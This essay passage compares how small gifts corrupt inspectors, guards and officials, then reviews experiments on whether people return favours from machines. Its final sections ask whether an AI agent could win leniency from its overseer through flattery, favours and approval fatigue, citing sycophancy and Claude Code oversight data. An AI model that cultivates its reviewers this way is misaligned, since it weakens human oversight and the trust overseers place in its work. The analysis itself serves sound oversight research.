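Later research mostly supports Sykes. Glaser and Fry (1987) found evidence of reciprocity and default in three Californian prisons, and cite a survey of a federal prison in Texas that also supported him. A study of Auburn prison in New York challenged his conclusions, but Glaser and Fry consider its data unsuitable. None of this shows that guards who overlook small offences go on to smuggle drugs, since they may stay equally lax for 20 years.

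Over several years Gene Palmer, an officer at the Clinton prison in New York, accepted paintings from Richard Matt, a convicted murderer, along with tips about other prisoners' offences. In return he gave Matt art supplies, lent him tools and let him alter the wiring behind the cells. In 2015 he took Matt a package of frozen hamburger meat without putting it through the metal detector. Another employee, Joyce Mitchell, had hidden hacksaw blades inside. Matt and a second murderer escaped that June, and Palmer went to jail for six months. He said he had not known about the blades. If that is true, he never decided to help anyone escape, but he had grown used to doing Matt favours without checking what they involved.

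The Ministry of Justice reports that authorities in England and Wales investigated 43 prison officers for inappropriate relationships with prisoners in 2019/20 and 49 in 2023/24. The true numbers are probably much higher. Researchers often describe such relationships as a first step towards smuggling, but many of their studies use the same data from Texas. Not every prisoner who befriends an officer has a plan. When Robert Worley and colleagues interviewed Texan prisoners for a 2003 study, some had wanted contraband to sell, but others had wanted romance or simply to cause trouble.

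### Oil inspectors and their friends

The Minerals Management Service, an agency of the US Interior Department, inspected offshore oil platforms in the Gulf of Mexico. In *Island Operating Company, et. al*, Mary Kendall (2010), then the department's acting inspector general, describes how inspectors at the agency's office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, accepted gifts from the companies they inspected.

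The companies bought inspectors lunch and paid about $100 a head to enter them in shooting tournaments. One inspector admitted attending 12 events at the companies' expense. Another estimated that the companies had bought him six or seven meals a year between 2000 and 2007. At the end of 2005, two inspectors flew to Atlanta on a private plane to watch a college football game with a manager from an oil contractor, whose friends had provided the tickets.

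These gifts did not clearly escalate. One inspector won a shotgun at a company-funded event in 2002, three years before the football trip, and the lunches continued throughout.

The gifts probably did not create the friendships either. Many of the inspectors had worked in the industry, and investigators found that some had known the company men since childhood. In a 2006 email, one of the inspectors on the Atlanta trip wrote that he accepted gifts only from "good friends that I wouldn't write up anyway". If he meant it, the companies gained nothing from the gifts, because he would have been lenient without them. He later denied ever neglecting his duties in exchange for a gift.

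One inspector received a much more valuable offer, a job. In June 2008 Island Operating Company, a contractor that ran platforms, told him it would like to hire him, and he asked a contact there whether it would pay $65,000 a year. During the talks he inspected four of the company's platforms and found no violations. He had found 16 violations in 47 earlier inspections of its platforms. The change is suspicious but could be due to chance. If the 16 violations came from separate inspections, four inspections at the same rate would all be clean about 19 per cent of the time.

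Federal prosecutors declined to bring a case. By then the gifts had largely stopped, because the agency had dismissed Donald Howard, a regional supervisor in New Orleans, in January 2007. Between August 2004 and July 2006, Howard accepted about $6,678 worth of gifts from Rowan, a drilling company, including a fishing trip, two hunting trips and meals. One of Rowan's rigs sank in a hurricane in September 2005, and Howard improperly sent the company a letter ordering it to salvage the wreck. Rowan had apparently asked for the letter, which seemed essential to its efforts to collect $90 million in insurance. Howard pleaded guilty only to leaving gifts off a disclosure form, and received a year's probation and a $3,000 fine.

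### The council storemen

Suppliers in Australia gave gifts more systematically. The New South Wales Independent Commission Against Corruption investigated gifts to the staff of 110 councils and other public bodies in an inquiry called Operation Jarek. Suppliers had given the staff more than A$116,000 in gifts, over half of it in gift vouchers, according to North Coast Voices (2012), a blog that reproduces parts of the commission's report.

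David Honeyman, an adviser at Queensland's anti-corruption agency, explains in his presentation *Review of ICAC Investigation Report October 2012* that the suppliers trained their salespeople to ask buyers about their families, hobbies and health. A 2006 sales manual from NCH, a chemicals company, recommended opening with a novelty such as a pen or key ring, because people who accept one "become psychologically indebted to help you".

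The gifts then grew with the size of the orders. Once they became bulky, the salesperson would suggest sending them to the buyer's home. Buyers who hid their gifts felt more grateful but also feared being found out. Some of them placed larger and larger orders to earn better gifts. When a buyer left the job, the salesperson lost interest in the buyer's family.

This is unusually good evidence of deliberate cultivation because it includes the sellers' own instructions as well as what buyers remembered afterwards. It is weaker evidence that the buyers' consciences changed. A voucher that grows with the order works like a commission, so a buyer may order more simply because it pays better.

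The commission found that 22 public employees had acted corruptly by accepting gifts in return for orders. RNZ reports that 41 officials and suppliers acted improperly in total. One of the 22 was Kerry Smith, a storeman who had worked for Yass Valley Council for 27 years. He also issued false invoices and received at least A$23,128 in payments, according to the Yass Tribune's *Smith to pay more*.

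In a much larger fraud at Bathurst, the storeman Geoffrey Hadley and a businessman cheated the council of an estimated A$1.4 million between 2005 and 2009. The Western Advocate, a local newspaper, reports that Hadley ordered more than 400 kilometres of safety mesh, little or none of which arrived. He divided the cost among several budgets so that no single amount stood out. His case does not establish that small gifts, such as key rings, led to the fraud. The commission discovered the wider gift-giving while investigating him, and he is not among the 22 people it found to have accepted gifts corruptly.

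Honeyman also describes an earlier case on the Gold Coast. Three council buyers received A$30,745 in benefits, mostly travel and accommodation, from a group of companies that sold the council A$2.75 million of goods. The benefits were worth about 1 per cent of the sales. One buyer received A$10,427 and placed orders worth A$300,000, while another received only slightly more and placed orders worth five times as much. All three knew the purchasing rules and could quote their own spending limits.

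### Leonard Francis and the Seventh Fleet

Leonard Francis, a Malaysian businessman known as Fat Leonard, supplied US Navy ships when they called at Asian ports. In 2015 he pleaded guilty to bribing Navy officers and defrauding the Navy of tens of millions of dollars.

One of those officers, Commander Michael Misiewicz, took up a post in Japan that gave him influence over where ships docked. In early 2011 Francis's company took Misiewicz's family to see *The Lion King* in Tokyo. Within months Misiewicz was sending Francis classified ship schedules and helping to steer ships to ports where the company could overcharge. Francis provided luxury travel and prostitutes. In 2016 a judge sentenced Misiewicz to six and a half years in prison. Francis was more direct with a junior sailor, Daniel Layug, whom his company paid $1,000 a month for schedules.

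Some of the other felony cases later failed. In 2022 a jury convicted four former officers but could not agree on a fifth, Rear Admiral Bruce Loveless, and prosecutors dropped the charges against him. In 2023 the judge threw out the four felony convictions because of prosecutors' misconduct, and the men pleaded guilty to misdemeanours. In 2024 she also set aside the felony guilty pleas of five other defendants.

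These reversals are a reason for caution about the details of the dinners and trips, particularly those that depend on Francis's word, though they do not mean that the events never happened. Francis was cooperating with prosecutors, hoping for a shorter sentence, and a story about how skilfully he had won over officers in the fleet made him a more valuable witness.

### The free cup of coffee

The police have argued about small gifts for longer than most professions. Sherman described a career in which an officer who accepts free coffee begins to see herself differently, and each later step then seems only slightly worse than the last. Michael Feldberg, writing in the same year, also opposed free coffee but thought most officers could tell it from a bribe. He objected because a café that gives away coffee, like the restaurant with the free hamburgers, may get more than its fair share of police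 protection.

Richard Kania, a criminologist and former police officer, argued in 1988 that police officers should be encouraged to accept free coffee from shopkeepers. He said shopkeepers often offer it out of gratitude, and an officer who refuses insults them and distances herself from the people she serves. Kania considered the coffee harmless if both sides understood it as thanks, but not if the shopkeeper expected the officer to overlook something.

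Kania is probably right about most shopkeepers, but his test is hard to apply. An officer cannot tell why someone has offered her a coffee, and a shopkeeper who was grateful at first may want a favour two years later. Recognising the motive may not protect her either. The decision makers in the Munich experiment knew that the producer wanted to influence them but favoured him anyway.

There is not much data on how corrupt relationships begin. In 1972 the Knapp Commission, which investigated corruption in the New York police, reported that free meals and similar gifts were extremely common. It called officers who accepted whatever small payments came their way "grass-eaters", and those who aggressively pursued large ones "meat-eaters". Most corrupt officers were grass-eaters. Some meat-eaters may have started as grass-eaters, but most grass-eaters evidently stopped well short of serious extortion.

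William DeLeon-Granados and William Wells (1998) compared police presence at restaurants that did and did not offer officers free or cheap food. Police presence was greater at the restaurants that offered it. This supports Feldberg's objection, even if the officers went there only to eat, because the other restaurants still got less protection. The study provides little evidence about Sherman's claim. To test that claim, a researcher would have to follow officers from departments with different rules on coffee and see how many later took bribes.

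### Cases that began with a large payment

Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's intelligence service in the 1990s, seldom used small gifts. He paid judges, politicians and television owners, many of whom were supposed to keep a check on the government, and he recorded the deals on video and kept receipts. John McMillan and Pablo Zoido analysed these records in *How to Subvert Democracy* (2004). The typical television owner received about 100 times as much as the typical politician, and one channel received five times as much as all the opposition politicians together. McMillan and Zoido concluded that Montesinos considered television the most dangerous check on the government. He paid people according to how much damage they could do to him, apparently regardless of how long he had known them.

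In one video from May 2000, he hands US$15,000 in cash to Alberto Kouri, an opposition politician who had won a seat in Congress the month before. Kouri then joined the government's side. A television channel broadcast the video that September, and the government collapsed within about two months. Kouri later received a six-year prison sentence. The video does not show whether the two men had exchanged favours before, but they'd had little time to do so since the election.

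Two Australian union officials also took cash. The AAP's *Corrupt former CFMEU officials jailed over bribes* reports that Darren Greenfield accepted four bribes totalling A$20,000 from the owner of a building company between November 2018 and June 2020. His son Michael accepted two, totalling A$10,000, in two and a half months. Each man's bribes averaged A$5,000. The payments could still have risen over time, but the averages give no sign of it, since Darren was paid over a longer period and did not receive more per bribe.

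Sometimes the person doing the checking starts the corrupt relationship. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Pelican* (2026) concerns an employee of an Australian government company who solicited a secret commission during a tender. A ban on gifts will not prevent such a demand, because a supplier who has given nothing can still face one.

### How gradual were the gradual cases?

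The table sets out the same facts for seven of these cases.

| Official | First known benefit | First known return | Time between them | Largest known exchange | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene Palmer | Paintings | Art supplies and other favours | Unclear | Unchecked package containing hacksaw blades | Six months in jail |
| Lake Charles inspectors | Lunches and tournament places | None proved | Not applicable | Football trip, with no proven return | No prosecution over gifts |
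| Donald Howard | Trips, meals and other gifts | Salvage letter | Probably over a year | Letter supporting a $90 million insurance claim | Dismissal and probation |
| Kerry Smith | Supplier gifts | Orders | Unclear | False invoices, for at least A$23,128 | Finding of corrupt conduct |
| Michael Misiewicz | Theatre tickets | Classified schedules | Months | Steering ships to chosen ports | Six and a half years in prison |
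| Alberto Kouri | US$15,000 in cash | Changing sides in Congress | Almost none | The same | Six years in prison |
| Darren Greenfield | Cash | Unclear | Unclear | A$20,000 over four payments | Prison sentence |

Howard and Misiewicz received small benefits at first, but their breaches were apparently serious from the start. Howard's first known favour in return was a letter that could help to secure $90 million, and Misiewicz's was classified information. This fits cultivation better than escalation. Smith's offences did get worse, if he placed orders in return for gifts before the false invoices began.

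Howard's case also suggests that the timing of a request can depend on the giver's needs. Rowan had been giving him gifts for about a year before the hurricane sank its rig. It could not have planned its request for a letter in advance, but by the time it needed one, it was already friendly with an official who was in a position to help.

### Why case histories mislead

People caught in corruption have reasons to describe a gradual slide into it. Richard Bistrong, who pleaded guilty to bribery after a foreign corruption investigation and now advises companies on preventing it, blames a slippery slope (Shirley, 2025, *The Slippery Slope & Your Culture of Integrity*). His account may be accurate, but almost anyone would rather confess to a series of small mistakes than to a decision to commit a crime. The Lake Charles inspectors, who still had something to lose, said instead that years of gifts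 had not affected them at all. Documents written at the time, such as a sales manual or an email, are better evidence than either account.

Another problem is that investigators write detailed histories of officials who became corrupt, but not of those who accepted the same gifts and stayed honest. Suppose that 90 per cent of corrupt officials once took small favours, and so did 85 per cent of honest ones. Nine in ten case histories would begin with a small favour, but corrupt officials would be only 1.06 times as likely as honest ones to have taken one (0.90 / 0.85), so taking one would be very weak evidence of corruption.

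In a department with 100 corrupt officials and 1,900 honest ones, 90 of the corrupt officials and 1,615 of the honest ones would have taken favours. An official who had taken favours would have a 5.3 per cent chance of being corrupt, compared with 5 per cent for all officials in the department.

The favours could still be harmful. Of the 295 officials who took none, 10 would be corrupt, or 3.4 per cent. If favours caused the whole difference between the two groups, a ban would reduce the number of corrupt officials from 100 to about 68. But, as with the 1,000 inspectors and their coffee, the difference could also arise just because corruptible people are keener on favours. More case histories of corrupt officials would not show which explanation is right.

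The real proportions are unknown, but Operation Jarek suggests that many people accept gifts without going on to anything as serious as Hadley's fraud. The Goulburn Post's *The gift of strife* reports that six employees of Goulburn Mulwaree council had received gift cards from suppliers. The council reprimanded four of them, and the other two are unlikely to become the subject of a case study.

Long relationships may also be easier to detect. Suppose that every corrupt exchange has a 3 per cent chance of coming to light. An official who takes 40 small bribes then has a 70 per cent chance of being caught, compared with 3 per cent for one who takes a single large bribe. If the two kinds of official were equally common, investigators would catch about 23 who took small bribes for every one who took a large bribe, and might well conclude that corruption is nearly always gradual. The bias could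 also run the other way, because large bribes attract more attention than small gifts.

Public attention also affects how widely a case becomes known. Kendall had planned to give the agency the usual 90 days to respond before publishing the Lake Charles findings. She released them early because the Deepwater Horizon oil rig had exploded in April 2010, even though most of the gifts dated from before 2007. Without the disaster, far fewer people would have heard about the shooting tournaments.

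### Looking for records of bribes over time

A large set of payments, with dates and amounts for each pair of people, would avoid some of these problems, but such data are hard to collect. Olimov (2024), in *Bribery, Secrecy, and Communication*, surveyed 429 firms in Tajikistan but asked only for their total bribes as a share of sales. Firms often refuse to list separate payments, either because they don't track them or because the list might expose their dealings with a particular official. They also may not be able to say whether they paid willingly or under pressure. Olimov found evidence of both, so a firm's total could rise because officials were demanding more, even if none of its relationships had deepened.

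Benjamin Olken and Patrick Barron (2009) observed bribes directly instead of asking people about them. Their observers rode with Indonesian truck drivers on 304 trips and recorded more than 6,000 illegal payments to police, soldiers and weigh-station staff. On one route, the payments tended to be larger closer to the destination. The drivers were paying different people at each stop, so the increase doesn't show escalation within a relationship, although the amounts alone might suggest it. Officials could charge more near the destination, Olken and Barron argued, because a driver who has nearly arrived has more to lose by turning back.

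Court judgments may be the most promising source. Chinese courts, for example, have published many bribery judgments that list who paid an official, when and how much. A researcher could compare the first payment in each relationship with the later ones. She would have to compare only payments made while the official held the same post, because an official promoted to a more powerful post can charge more. She would also need to know what the official did for each payment, since larger bribes may buy larger favours.

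Court judgments probably understate how often bribery starts small. Prosecutors concentrate on payments that they can prove and that will lengthen the sentence, so they may leave out the dinners and cigarettes that came first. If a judgment begins with a large bribe, the official may have started there, or may have first accepted two years of lunches that prosecutors left out.

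## Do people return favours from machines?

An AI system may finish a reviewer's paperwork so that she can leave early, much as a plant manager might move a delivery for an inspector. She may not feel she owes the system anything, because the norm of returning favours developed between people. Experiments since the 1990s suggest that people often like helpful machines and come to rely on them, but return favours to them less readily than to other people.

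### Owing, liking and relying

A reviewer who feels indebted to a helpful AI system might pass one doubtful piece of its work and consider the favour repaid. If she likes the system, she may give it the benefit of the doubt every time, whether or not it has helped her lately. If she relies on it, she may stop checking its work, or object to switching it off, because her job would be harder without it.

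Psychologists have studied indebtedness mainly between people. In an experiment in *The psychological, computational, and neural foundations of indebtedness*, participants expected 20 seconds of electric shocks. They learned how much of 20 yuan an anonymous partner had apparently spent to shorten the shocks, estimated how much the partner expected back, and then decided how much of their own 25 yuan to give the partner. If indebtedness depends on what the helper gives up and expects in return, people should feel little of it towards machines. An AI system gives up nothing obvious when it tidies a spreadsheet, and few users suppose it expects repayment.

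But a helper may not need good intentions to make someone feel indebted. *Revisiting the effects of helper intentions on gratitude and indebtedness* (Chan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2006 finding by the psychologist Jo-Ann Tsang that people felt more grateful for a favour, but not more indebted, if they thought the helper meant well. So a machine with no intentions might still make someone feel indebted to it.

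### Early experiments with computers and robots

In *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, Fogg and Nass (1997) gave 76 people two tasks. In the first, a computer appeared to search the web for information they needed and produced either very useful or mediocre results. In the second, people could compare colours on a screen for as long as they liked, supposedly to help the computer match its palette to human vision. Half stayed at the same computer for the second task and half moved to an identical one.

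Among people who had received very useful results, those who stayed made 11.0 comparisons on average and those who moved made 5.9. Those who stayed also worked longer (104 seconds against 60) and made fewer mistakes. Among people who had received mediocre results, those who stayed did worse work than those who moved, which Fogg and Nass interpreted as retaliation.

This looks like reciprocity, since a good mood after a useful search should have made people more helpful to either computer. But each group had only about 19 people, and the paper doesn't report measuring whether anyone felt indebted. Some people may just have thought a computer that had already proved competent would make better use of their effort.

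In *Can a Robot Bribe a Human?*, Sandoval, Brandstetter and Bartneck (2016) tried something closer to bribery. Sixty people each played 20 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a small humanoid robot and earned 50 cents for each win. With half of them, the robot sometimes changed its gesture to lose, which increased their winnings by 20 to 25 per cent. The robot later asked everyone to describe a series of pictures, a deliberately tedious task they could stop at any time.

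All but three people agreed to help. But people the robot had let win described only 5.5 pictures on average, compared with 10.1 for the others, even though they rated the robot as more likeable. Bribed people described about 3.7 pictures if the robot had bluntly told them "I need your help later" while losing on purpose, and about 7 if it had only told them to enjoy the extra money. Only two people mentioned an obligation to reciprocate.

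So people can like a machine more and still do less for it. But the experiment had no human briber, so it does not show that a person would have got more in return for the same favour. The favour was also a form of cheating, which may have put some people off.

In 2019 Lee and Liang tested the foot-in-the-door technique with a robot and found that people were more likely to agree to a request if the robot had made a smaller one first. This is evidence that people like to act consistently, even with a robot. The robot had given them nothing, so the study does not show whether people return favours from robots.

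### Has the novelty worn off?

Nass and his colleagues explained their results with the "computers are social actors" theory, which holds that people automatically apply social rules to computers. In an early test, published in 1994, people rated a computer tutor's performance. They seemed to be polite to the tutor, giving it an average of 5.6 when they answered on its own machine but 4.5 when they answered on another machine in a different room.

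In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated this test with 132 people, compared with 20 in the original, and found an average score of 5.7 on both machines. Heyselaar suggests that people treat technology socially only while it is new to them, and cites a 2003 study of a text chatbot and a 2021 study of robots that also found no effect. Heyselaar also acknowledges that people may now assume computers share data, and so were polite to both. This fits the scores fairly well, since both were close to the original polite score, though the comparison is between different groups of people.

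The failed replication weakens the theory but does not directly contradict Fogg and Nass, because it tested politeness rather than repayment. It may also have little bearing on chatbots. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* accepts the result for desktop computers but predicts that people will still respond socially to large language models (LLMs), which are newer and give richer social cues.

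### People exploit machines that cooperate

Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, tested whether people would repay an AI's trust at their own expense. In their Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player can share the gains, for 70 points each, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Each point was worth 2 cents. The researchers made the AI cooperate as often as human players had.

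Second players repaid a human's trust 75 per cent of the time and an AI's trust 34 per cent of the time. Eighty-three per cent had predicted that the AI would cooperate, compared with 79 per cent for a human partner, so expecting the AI to be selfish does not explain the difference.

A first player who trusts may only be hoping for 70 points, so the second player might not see the trust as a kindness. Karpus and colleagues therefore designed another game, in which the partner takes a risk that can benefit only the participant. In this game, 43 per cent of people repaid a human's kindness, while 22 per cent repaid an AI's. Those who took advantage of the AI also felt less guilty than those who took advantage of a human.

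*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared the American results with new ones from Japan. The table gives the share of people who cooperated. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two players choose at the same time, and each earns more by betraying a partner who cooperates.

| Game and role | US, human partner | US, AI partner | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner |
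|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

The paper's abstract says that people in Japan do not exploit machines, which is a little too strong. The 10-point gap among second players was not statistically significant, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a much larger gap. The evidence for a difference between the countries is stronger. On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese participants who exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, compared with 0.7 for Americans. The Japanese data were collected in the summer of 2021, before ChatGPT, so attitudes in either country may have changed since.

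Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, a wider review of 162 studies that compared human partners with artificial ones that performed equally well. People were clearly less generous and helpful towards the artificial partners and felt somewhat less moral concern, including guilt. Yet they trusted both kinds of partner about equally.

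People do not seem to treat a machine much better when it acts for a person or an institution. When Karpus and colleagues told some American participants that the AI was earning money for an institution, they still exploited it in the Trust game. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people bargained in groups of three over how to split 12 points. All the players were human, but the researchers labelled some of them as AI. In mixed groups, the players labelled as AI earned about 18 per cent less per round. The gap was almost the same whether the instructions described the AI as independent or as acting for a person, and there was little sign that it changed over ten rounds with the same partners.

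People may also feel less pressure to accept a generous offer when it comes from a language model. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports two experiments on social norms with 2,658 people. Participants considered it more acceptable to reject a generous offer from an LLM acting for someone than the same offer from a human. A reviewer can probably decline an AI's help without the awkwardness of refusing a coffee from a colleague.

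Repeated dealings may matter more than kindness in whether people return favours from machines. Sandoval and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people played the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly against partners who copied the player's last move. People reciprocated as much with robots as with humans. They could do so without any sense of debt, because a player who betrays such a partner loses money in the next round.

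### When somebody else pays

In the games that Karpus and colleagues ran, people who repaid the AI gave up their own money. An overseer usually repays a favour at her principal's expense, and the decision makers in the Munich experiment were more willing to do that than to repay at their own expense. The games may therefore underestimate how far an overseer would favour a machine. Nobody seems to have repeated the Munich experiment with an AI giving the gift.

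Malmendier and Schmidt's model illustrates what might happen. In the earlier example, a gift raised the weight the decision maker placed on the giver's payoff from 0.5 to 0.75, which was enough to outweigh the client's loss of six tokens.

Suppose instead that both sellers are AI systems and that she gives each a weight of only 0.1, while the client's weight stays at 0.5. A gift that raises the giver's weight by the same proportion, to 0.15, adds 0.8 to the value she places on its 16-token sale. She would then favour the giver only if choosing its product left the client less than 1.6 tokens worse off. On these assumptions, people's low regard for machines would protect the client when the giver's product was much worse, but not when the two products were almost equally good.

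### Flattery, closeness and habit

Many recent experiments with AI systems measure trust or liking instead of repayment. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), participants played a trust game in which they could send up to 100 points to an AI. The AI received triple the amount sent and decided how much to return. The amount sent measures how much participants trust the AI, but participants have no favour to repay.

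*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested how flattery affects people who discuss an interpersonal conflict with an AI model. Those who used a sycophantic model, which tended to take their side, rated themselves 1.08 points more in the right than those who used a less agreeable one, and were 0.53 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model's morals more (by 0.31 points) and were more inclined to use it again (by 0.51). These results show that flattery made people want more of the model's advice, but not that they felt they owed it anything.

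Closeness may depend on not knowing that the partner is a machine. Heidelberg University's *When Artificial Intelligence Creates Stronger Emotional Closeness than a Human* describes studies in which people felt closer to chatbots than to human partners, apparently because the chatbots disclosed more supposedly personal information. People who were told in advance that they were talking to an AI felt less close and put less effort into their answers. An AI's overseer would normally know that it is an AI.

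Longer trials suggest that people can come to rely on a chatbot more while liking it less. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran randomised trials with about 3,500 people, some of whom used models that the researchers had adjusted to seek a relationship with the user. Over four weeks, people enjoyed these models less but showed more signs of attachment and a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future. Heyselaar describes a three-week study of a chatbot friend in which participants also rated it less likeable with each conversation.

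In another four-week trial, Cathy Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT and different kinds of conversation. People who used it more reported more loneliness and emotional dependence. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so people who were already lonely may have chosen to use it more.

Students in an experiment at the University of British Columbia texted either a stranger or a chatbot. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, the chatbot expressed more empathy, but students responded in kind more often when texting a person. One of the researchers, Li, said that with a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back". *The Benefits of Prosociality towards AI Agents* (2025) suggests people may find it less rewarding to help an AI because it will stay friendly whether they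 help or not. If so, an assistant that became less friendly towards unhelpful users might get more help from them.

For current systems, the evidence is strongest for reliance, since people trust machines about as much as they trust each other and want to return to those that flatter them. Liking is real but less stable. There is little direct evidence of indebtedness, although few experiments have tested for it with modern language models, and none seems to have tracked people over time who depend on one at work.

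### People who took a machine's side

People sometimes help a machine that has done nothing for them. Imperial College London's *Humans protect AI bots from playtime exclusion, finds Imperial study* describes an experiment in which people playing a virtual ball game tended to include an AI player that another player had left out. They had no favour to return, so sympathy or a sense of fairness explains their behaviour better than reciprocity does.

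The same is probably true of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was testing the company's language model LaMDA for discriminatory and hateful speech. In 2022 he concluded that it was sentient. He put it in touch with a lawyer and argued publicly that Google should ask for its consent before experimenting on it. Google put him on leave and then dismissed him. His case shows that an AI can win over someone who is testing it. But he argued that LaMDA was a person with rights, not that he owed it anything, and that argument didn't depend on LaMDA having helped him.

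Many more people campaigned for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model known for its warmth. It also became known for flattery after an update in April 2025, which OpenAI soon withdrew. When OpenAI replaced the model in ChatGPT that August, users protested so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers within days. They protested again before OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Some described losing a friend or partner, and others said the model had helped them through illness or loneliness.

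Some of these users were clearly grateful, but they were also asking to keep something they enjoyed or depended on. Attachment is enough to explain their requests, even if they felt no debt to the model. It would be better evidence of repayment if people had campaigned to save a model that had helped them but that they no longer used.

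## Could an AI win leniency from its overseer through small accommodations?

Suppose a software company employs a reviewer to check every change an AI agent makes to its code. The agent answers her questions at once, agrees with most of her suggestions and drafts the monthly report she hates writing. By June she is passing changes she would have sent back in January. The agent may have won her over, much as a plant manager wins over an inspector. But she may instead be overworked, or the agent may have become better at its job.

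The argument that small accommodations could make overseers like her lenient has five premises:

1. An AI system can offer things that overseers value.
2. Overseers respond by judging its work less strictly than they otherwise would, whatever its quality.
3. The response grows as the accommodations continue.
4. Overseers' judgement can shift without anyone noticing.
5. The system aims at this leniency, or its training rewards it.

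If the fifth premise is false, some overseers may still become lenient, but nothing pushes the system towards whatever makes them so. The third premise is less essential, because one small gift from a stranger swayed many people in the Munich experiment.

### What the system can offer

The first premise is plainly true. An AI agent can save its overseer hours, help with work unrelated to the review, and agree with her. Current systems readily agree with users. In a study published in Science in March 2026, 11 leading models affirmed users' positions nearly 50 per cent more often than people did, according to the neuroscience news site The Transmitter.

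Companies buy AI systems to save people time, so a firm can't ban an AI's small accommodations to its overseer without giving up much of what it paid for. A meat plant, by contrast, has no legitimate reason to buy its inspector lunch.

### Does pleasantness buy leniency?

People seem to return favours to machines less readily than to each other, so the second premise is more plausible if it rests on liking and reliance rather than a sense of debt. Participants in the Science study trusted the flattering models more and often described them as "objective", "fair" or "honest". A reviewer who mistakes an AI's agreement for objectivity will see no reason to guard against the agreement.

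Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had AI advisers try to persuade people to choose particular answers to reasoning questions. Of their tactics, flattery had the strongest association with success. But the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so the advisers may have flattered people who were already starting to agree.

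These studies measure whether people accept a machine's advice, not whether they go easy on its work. Nobody seems to have tested the second premise directly. A researcher could do so by giving all reviewers the same help with their paperwork, with half getting it from the agent under review and half from an unrelated system. If the first group let more planted errors through, the agent's favours would be the likely cause.

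### Does the response build up?

The best evidence on slow influence by AI comes from politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation with an AI that openly tried to persuade them. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

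This counts against the third premise, but political opinion is an imperfect stand-in for oversight. The covert chatbot used arguments rather than favours, and it argued against what people already believed. An accommodating agent encourages a reviewer to do what she may already want to do, since passing a change is usually quicker than rejecting it. The policy may also have come up rarely, whereas a reviewer may judge the agent's work fifty times a day. And she can become lenient without changing her mind, if she still believes in careful review but reads less of the code. But she has professional training and may have to answer for what she passes, so she could be harder to influence than a member of the public.

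Even strong persuasive effects tend to fade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI moved people's views by 12.9 percentage points immediately after a conversation. When the researchers contacted the same people again in September 2026, only 1.9 points remained. In a separate study of charitable giving, they detected no effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

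Effects that fade can still accumulate if they come often enough. If each contact adds an amount *a*, and a share *r* of the existing effect survives until the next contact, the total approaches

a / (1 − r)

Suppose an effect shrinks at a steady rate to 15 per cent of its size over 100 days. With one contact every 100 days, the total never exceeds 1.18 times the effect of a single contact. With daily contact, about 98 per cent of the effect remains the next day, so the total can reach about 53 times. Real effects probably fade fastest at first, and a daily favour may stop pleasing anyone, so the true figure would be lower. The result from Velez and colleagues suggests that the covert arguments in their experiment were too weak or too rare to add up to much.

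Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive power AI shows in experiments has not shown up in the real world. If that is right, we should be cautious about assuming that overseers are an exception.

### How approval changes with experience

Usage records from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, offer evidence closer to the case of a person overseeing an AI. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it act without approving each step in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and that this rose to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for newcomers.

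Anthropic attributes this to a change in how users supervise, from approving every step to intervening when something goes wrong. This is probably true of many users, but someone who no longer approves each step also has more occasion to interrupt, so a higher interruption rate need not mean closer attention. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session. Lighter supervision accompanied better work among Anthropic's own staff, whose interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025 while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

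Users are much less careful with small, repeated decisions than with whole plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that they reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes but only 3 per cent of its requests for permission to take a single action. Most of those requests are probably safe. To test how well people spot dangerous ones, the company had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

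The post promotes an automatic check that blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, and the testers were not risking their own projects. Testers who clicked through everything may also have reached 50 requests sooner, which would exaggerate the decline. Still, the experiment suggests that the reviewer's attention in June could have collapsed through repetition alone, even if the agent had never done her a favour.

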